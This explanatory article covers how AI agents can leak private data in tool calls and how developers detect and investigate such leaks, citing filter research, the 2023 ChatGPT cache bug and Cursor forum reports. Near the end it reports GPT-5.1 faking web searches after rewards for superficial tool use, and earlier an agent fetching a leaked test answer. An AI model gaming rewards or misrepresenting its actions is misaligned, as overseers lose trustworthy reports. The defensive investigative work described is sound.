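A Bloom filter with a 1% false-positive rate uses about 9.6 bits per string, so a million strings fit into 1.2 megabytes. The filter doesn't contain the strings themselves, but it should still be protected because anyone who obtains it can test guesses such as names or short codes.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used a Bloom filter to check a model's output, as it was generated, against a list of ten-token sequences from training text. Whenever the next token would have completed a listed sequence, the software chose a different token. Listing every such sequence in 800 gigabytes of training text would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, but the researchers reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out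 rare sequences. GPT-Neo 6B reproduced more than 12,000 test passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occurred too rarely to be on the list.

Rare strings matter most in browsing traces, since a session identifier may occur only once. The developer should therefore list every sensitive value and store each one whole, because many are shorter than ten tokens. Rejecting the whole call is also better than replacing a token, because a replacement could turn a valid address into a wrong one.

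Exact blocking also misses near copies, which is a more serious weakness. With the filter on, the models often wrote nearly the same text with changed spelling, spacing or punctuation. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant with a similar filter, stopped before completing a famous function, but it wrote the same code with French names when Ippolito and colleagues translated the variable names in the prompt into French. A tool call could similarly contain an abbreviated name, such as "M. Lindqvist", or a misspelled one. Tiwari and Suh's later results suggest that such near copies could be common. Exact blocking works better for session identifiers, because only exact copies of them matter.

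A blocklist containing Marta's name would also stop her from booking her own trip, unless the checker applies the list only to values absent from the context. The list covers only strings the developer knows about, and removing those from the traces before training is safer. A blocklist is therefore most useful for a model that has already been trained on uncleaned traces.

### Domain allowlists

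An allowlist restricts an agent to approved websites. This limits who can receive a leak and suits agents with a narrow job, such as searching one company's manuals. It doesn't prevent leaks to the approved websites themselves. An AI travel agent needs access to `casadorio.example`, so an allowlist would let Marta's session identifier through to the hotel. The search provider also has to be on the list, so it would receive her name.

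An approved site may also redirect the agent to an unapproved one, so the software has to check every redirect. Anthropic warns that lookalike domains, such as "amazon" written with a Cyrillic "а", can bypass a filter.

### Ten leaks in a million calls

Suppose an agent makes a million calls, and ten of them contain a leak. A checker detects 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. These rates are invented because nobody seems to have published real ones for memorised strings in tool calls.

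| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |

Only about one flagged call in 1,050 is a leak. Reviewing every flagged call for 30 seconds would take one person about 83 hours. Users would notice the false alarms too, since 11% of 12-call runs would contain at least one if the errors are independent. For half of the flagged calls to be leaks, the checker could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 105,000.

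At this ratio, a response has to be cheap enough to apply to 10,000 harmless calls:

| Response | Effect on a harmless call | Sensible for every flagged call? |
|---|---|---|
| Strip an optional parameter | The page usually still opens | Yes |
| Return the call to the model for another attempt | One or two extra steps | Yes, with a limit on attempts |
| Send the call but log it | None | Only for low-risk values, because it doesn't stop a leak |
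| Ask the user | An interruption | No |
| Ask a staff member | A delay and about 30 seconds of work | No |
| End the run | The task fails | No |

When the software sends a blocked call back to the model, the error message shouldn't repeat the blocked value, because the value would then be in the context and the next attempt might pass the check. A log of flagged calls contains private data, so it needs the same protection as raw traces.

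OpenAI sometimes shows users the information that a request would send and asks them to confirm it. This makes sense if the information is their own. But if the agent memorised it from a trace, asking would reveal Marta's name to a stranger, who couldn't judge whether it was safe to send. OpenAI also notes that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking. One compromise is to vary the response with the sensitivity of the data. *PrivWeb* (2025), an add-on for web agents, protects less sensitive information by default and can pause the agent to let the user decide. In a user study, it reduced perceived privacy risks without adding mental effort.

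Human review becomes practical if the developer combines the origin check with a blocklist. Suppose a Bloom filter matches 80% of the 9.5 detected leaks and wrongly matches 1% of the 10,000 harmless calls. One person could review the resulting 7.6 leaks and about 100 false alarms in under an hour. This assumes that the errors of the two methods are independent and that the list leaves out common values such as Wikipedia addresses. The calls that match only the origin check can still go through the automatic steps, since they may include misspelt names and strings the developer never listed.

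## Finding the cause of a suspicious tool call

A reviewer might find that an agent was about to search for `Marta Lindqvist quiet hotel Lisbon` for a user who never mentioned her. The model may have memorised her name, but other faults could lead to the same call, and each needs a different repair. For example, retraining the model won't help if the name came from a shared cache, which would need to be emptied instead.

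### Possible causes and what each predicts

| Cause | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|
| Memorised training data | The string is in the training data but not in the model's context. |
| Invention | The string is in neither, and repeated runs usually produce different ones. |
| A web page | The string is in a tool result that the model read before the call. |
| The agent's stored memory | The string is in a note that the software inserted into the context. |
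| A server fault | The string belongs to somebody who was using the service at about the same time. |
| A logging or routing error | The model's raw output differs from what the log shows or the recipient received. |

An agent can copy another agent's entire search query from a web page. *Glasseek* (2026), a report on training and evaluating search agents, describes an agent that found another agent's published trace while working on the same question. Such a trace can contain intermediate queries and reasoning as well as the answer. Some developers publish their training traces, so even a query that matches the training data word for word could have come from a web page.

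The order of events can reveal the cause of a suspicious tool call. In one case from *Glasseek*, a search result contained the words "Ground Truth Answer: Churreria El Moro". The agent then opened the paper and asked for "the ground truth answer". An investigator who hadn't seen the earlier search result might have concluded that the model had memorised the test.

### Why models invent addresses

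Web addresses follow a few common patterns, so their format appears in a huge number of training examples, but a detail such as an article number may appear only once. Suppose an address has 12 tokens of standard format, each with a probability of 0.99, followed by six digits that the model can only guess. The model writes the format correctly 89% of the time but gets the article number right only once in a million. It will still write some number, because addresses in the training data are rarely cut off, so the model gives an incomplete address a very low probability.

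Whether the address works is weak evidence of its origin, because a memorised address may have expired and an invented one, such as `casadorio.example/rooms`, may happen to exist. An investigator also shouldn't open an address that contains a session identifier, since it could lead to a stranger's booking.

Models can invent names by combining a common first name with a common surname, so finding a real person with the same name doesn't prove that the model memorised it.

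### Preserving the evidence

The investigator should first save everything needed to repeat the call:

- the raw tool call and its full context, as in the audit before release, including any stored notes
- the model version, temperature and other sampling settings
- the request identifier and the time

The model version is easy to lose if the service chooses a model automatically. Server logs may also be scheduled for deletion, which the operator should suspend.

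The agent's own explanation is not reliable evidence of the cause. In *Agent response for user input that wasn't mine*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes building a personal website when the agent produced a long text about remote servers. When the user asked why, the agent apologised and said its internal context had become "crossed" with something else. A model normally can't inspect the servers it runs on, so it can write such an explanation whether or not it's true.

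### Searching the context and the memory store

Next, the investigator searches the saved context for the string, including encoded and reformatted versions. If the string is in a tool result, the model could have copied it from there. Replaying the call without that result shows whether the model needed it to produce the string. If the saved context is complete and doesn't contain the string, the model can't have copied it word for word from a page or a stored note.

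Material that seems to belong to a stranger may be the user's own. In *Someone's session output into my computer*, a 2026 thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, a user asked about one project and got an answer about a file converter. Staff noticed in the screenshot that the converter was on the user's own drive. They suspected that the user had opened a parent folder containing several projects, giving the agent access to all of them. An agent can read files that nobody mentions, so this explanation was possible even though the user said the chat had never mentioned the converter.

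Stored memory needs a separate search because the software may retrieve different notes for each request. Chen and colleagues planted three made-up codes in each of 500 chat histories and prompted the agents to reveal them. Each code was one of about 5.6 billion possible strings, so an agent that wrote one had almost certainly got it from memory storage. When that storage kept users' original messages, the extraction rate for Gemma 3 12B, an open model, was 47% when the software retrieved one piece of history per prompt and about 90% when it retrieved six. Storing only key facts cut the rate by about 60%.

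These were deliberate attempts at extraction, so the rates don't predict how often stored notes appear in ordinary tool calls. Summaries can keep details from deleted messages, so an investigator should search summaries and other derived copies too. If Marta's name comes from the current user's earlier trip with her, the agent's memory is working as intended, but if the note belongs to another customer, the store has failed to keep users apart.

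### Checking server and cache logs

A shared cache can put another user's data into the context even when the agent has no long-term memory. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, calls this the most common privacy bug its author sees in agent systems. A tool's own code may store nothing but rely on a cache or search index that serves many users. For example, if a cache stores booking results under the query "my next hotel" without identifying the user, it could return one traveller's reservation to another.

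A well-documented fault of this type affected ChatGPT in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, it occurred as follows:

1. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, and reused a pool of connections to it.
2. Each connection handled requests and responses as two queues.
3. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, that response stayed in the connection.
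4. The next request on the same connection, perhaps for a different user, could collect the leftover response.

The leftover data usually caused an error, but if it was of the expected type, the server accepted it as valid. A change to the server at 1 a.m. on 20 March sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. The fault may also have exposed payment-related information, such as names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

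OpenAI combined several data sources to identify the affected users. It also added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. Each faulty request had come from the right account, so in other investigations, a log that links a conversation to one account doesn't rule out a similar fault unless it also records whose data the server returned.

Timing helps distinguish a server fault from memorisation. A server fault is likely to affect several users in the same period and stop after a repair, whereas a memorised string can reappear for as long as the model is in use. A string created after the training data was collected can't have been memorised, so if the hotel confirms that it issued `8f3a91c2` yesterday, the string didn't come from the model's weights.

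### Searching the training data

If the context and logs don't explain the string, the developer should search the exact files used for training, including any copies that the cleaning script changed. If software converts the recordings into conversations for fine-tuning, as in Greco and colleagues' pipeline, the developer should search both the recordings and the conversations.

A match for a long random value is strong evidence that the model memorised it. Suppose the traces contain 50,000 random eight-character hexadecimal identifiers. An identifier the model invented at random would match one of them about once in 86,000 attempts. Even if the investigator had initially considered invention 20 times as likely as memorisation, a match would favour memorisation by roughly 4,300 to 1, assuming a memorised identifier always matches.

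Finding no match rules out only the data the developer searched. The string may come from the original model's pre-training data, which another company may hold without ever having published it.

### Replaying the call

The investigator can then give the saved context to the same model many times, with outgoing traffic blocked. The replays should use the original temperature and a few others, because a memorised string may appear only at some settings.

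A few failed attempts to reproduce the string prove little. If the chance of a leak is 2.4% per call, as in the earlier example at a temperature of 1, all ten of ten replays will miss the string 78% of the time. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can instead calculate the chance that the model produces the complete string.

If the model writes `8f3a91c2` in several independent replays, a random guess is no longer a plausible explanation. But repetition alone doesn't prove memorisation, because models also produce certain made-up strings often, such as `12345678`. With greedy decoding, even an invented string will normally appear in every replay.

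### Comparing with an earlier model

Finally, the developer can give the same context to the model as it was before fine-tuning. If that model also writes the string, the traces are probably not the source. If it doesn't, the traces are a more likely source, although fine-tuning can also make a model produce strings it memorised in pre-training. Comparing the model with a control trained without the suspected trace provides stronger evidence.

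### Reports from Cursor users

Someone outside the company can do little of this. Users of a commercial agent usually can't see the complete prompt, the server logs or the training data. They can search the web for the string, but finding it there doesn't show where the model got it, and a private trace wouldn't be there. Searching also sends the string to another company.

In *Potential leaked user prompts in weird reasoning*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes giving the agent a database task in a November 2025 version of the editor. The agent was running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its reasoning suddenly included lines labelled as a user's questions about the phrase "it is not hard to verify that". Staff replied that Cursor isolates user data, and suggested that the model had hallucinated the lines or taken them from a text file in the project. The user knew of no such file and couldn't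 reproduce the output. The forum later closed the thread automatically, without a published finding on the cause.

The public evidence in this case fits an invented conversation, a memorised one or a server fault. The questions contain no name or code that would help identify a source. They also appeared in the agent's reasoning, so this was not a leaked tool call.

*Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, by canardleteer (July 2026), describes a much closer match. The user was working on a Rust programming project on a Linux computer. After several normal steps, the agent tried to open a file in a named person's home folder on a Mac. It then searched for related files, tried a path on a Windows drive, and wrote a design document in Chinese for an unrelated project. None of the paths existed on the user's computer.

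canardleteer published the sequence of tool calls. It included no web search, and the agent had written the foreign path before any file search that contained it. This makes a web page or a local file an unlikely source. Staff replied that the model had invented the content and that models can generate very specific names and coherent projects. The user suggested training data as another possible source. Staff opened a ticket, but the thread contains no result.

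The mixture of Mac and Windows paths is weak evidence against a server fault that delivered one other person's session. It is consistent with the model inventing the paths or recalling them from several recorded sessions. Finding the project's unusual name in the training data would be strong evidence of memorisation, but only someone with access to that data could check.

Staff gave more technical evidence in *Cross-session content leakage*, another 2026 thread. A Windows user had asked about a serial port, and the agent ran commands containing unfamiliar file paths. Staff traced the request to one host and one user and found no other sessions mixed in. They also argued that the paths must be invented because every command returned a "file not found" error.

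The log check is good evidence against a mix-up between sessions, though outsiders can't verify it. The argument about errors is weak because the commands ran on the user's own computer, where a real path from a stranger's computer would normally fail too. Neither finding rules out memorisation.

Staff also described the behaviour as a known issue with one model that Cursor's automatic mode had selected. If such reports are concentrated on one model, the cause is more likely in that model than in shared servers, but this wouldn't show whether the model invented the content or memorised it.

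Other threads leave the same question open. In *Foreign code in agent response*, staff found that only the user's account was linked to the chat, and they attributed the unrelated code to "training patterns". That could mean generic code learned from thousands of projects, which wouldn't count as memorisation of a specific string. In *Cursor agent leaking another user's code to my IDE*, José reported a similar mixture of Chinese text, foreign code and an unfamiliar path in 2025, but the thread closed without a reply from staff.

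Details in user reports can help investigators decide which logs to check first. In *Chat responses leaking other user's content?*, the user had pressed the stop button and resubmitted a request shortly before an unrelated answer appeared. Cancelled requests triggered the ChatGPT fault in 2023, so a leftover response is worth investigating as a cause. Staff promised to examine the logs, but the thread closed without a public result. In *Cursor able to view and visit other user's Web UI chats*, the user reported briefly seeing a list of other people's chats. Staff first asked whether the chats might be the user's own. Ordinary software normally fills such a list, so model memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

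### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

Outsiders had more evidence in a 2025 incident involving Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches their site appeared in. In September, some owners began to see long, personal texts among the usual short queries. Jason Packer, who runs an analytics firm, counted about 200 of these texts for one site, according to heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*. They all began with the address of an OpenAI page about ChatGPT.

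Packer and Slobodan Manić, a web consultant, tested ChatGPT for weeks. According to TechSpot, they found a version of its page whose `hints=search` setting made ChatGPT search the web for nearly every prompt. A bug in that page's prompt box apparently added the page's address to each query. Google split the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", so the queries appeared in the reports of sites that ranked highly for those words.

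BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places* reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to a glitch in how it routed a "small number of search queries". The company didn't confirm that ChatGPT had been sending searches to Google. After OpenAI's statement, Packer suspected that software meant to reduce a prompt to a few search terms had sent the whole prompt instead.

The shared address and the link to one version of the page make a software fault much more likely than memorisation. The texts were probably what current users had just typed. A website owner who saw only one query couldn't have known this, because a memorised prompt from an old trace would look the same. According to heise, even after the tests Packer wouldn't claim to be completely certain that the texts were ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI gave no exact number of affected queries, and Packer and Manić didn't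 know whether the fix had stopped every form of the leak.

Strange entries in Search Console can also have a harmless explanation. In August 2026, website owners noticed queries such as "Yes, pricing." Search Engine Journal's *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console* explains that these were replies people had typed into Google's AI Mode. Google counts each follow-up as a new query and includes it in the normal report.

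### Published accounts from developers

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published an account showing that a live tool call came from a memorised browsing trace. The closest case is what OpenAI called "Calculator Hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted by Jayjader in a forum post, the company found the problem in an evaluation built from real user traffic and traced it to a bug that had rewarded superficial use of web tools during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* later included the behaviour among its deception tests.

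This shows that a developer with enough access can trace strange tool calls back to training. However, searching the training data for the text of those calls would probably not have revealed the cause, because the model had learned a habit rather than memorised a string.

The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that memorised browsing data never leaks, because few investigations seem to look for it. In the Cursor threads, staff describe checking requests, logs and accounts, but nobody mentions searching the training data. Cursor probably couldn't do that search for models supplied by other companies, such as Claude.
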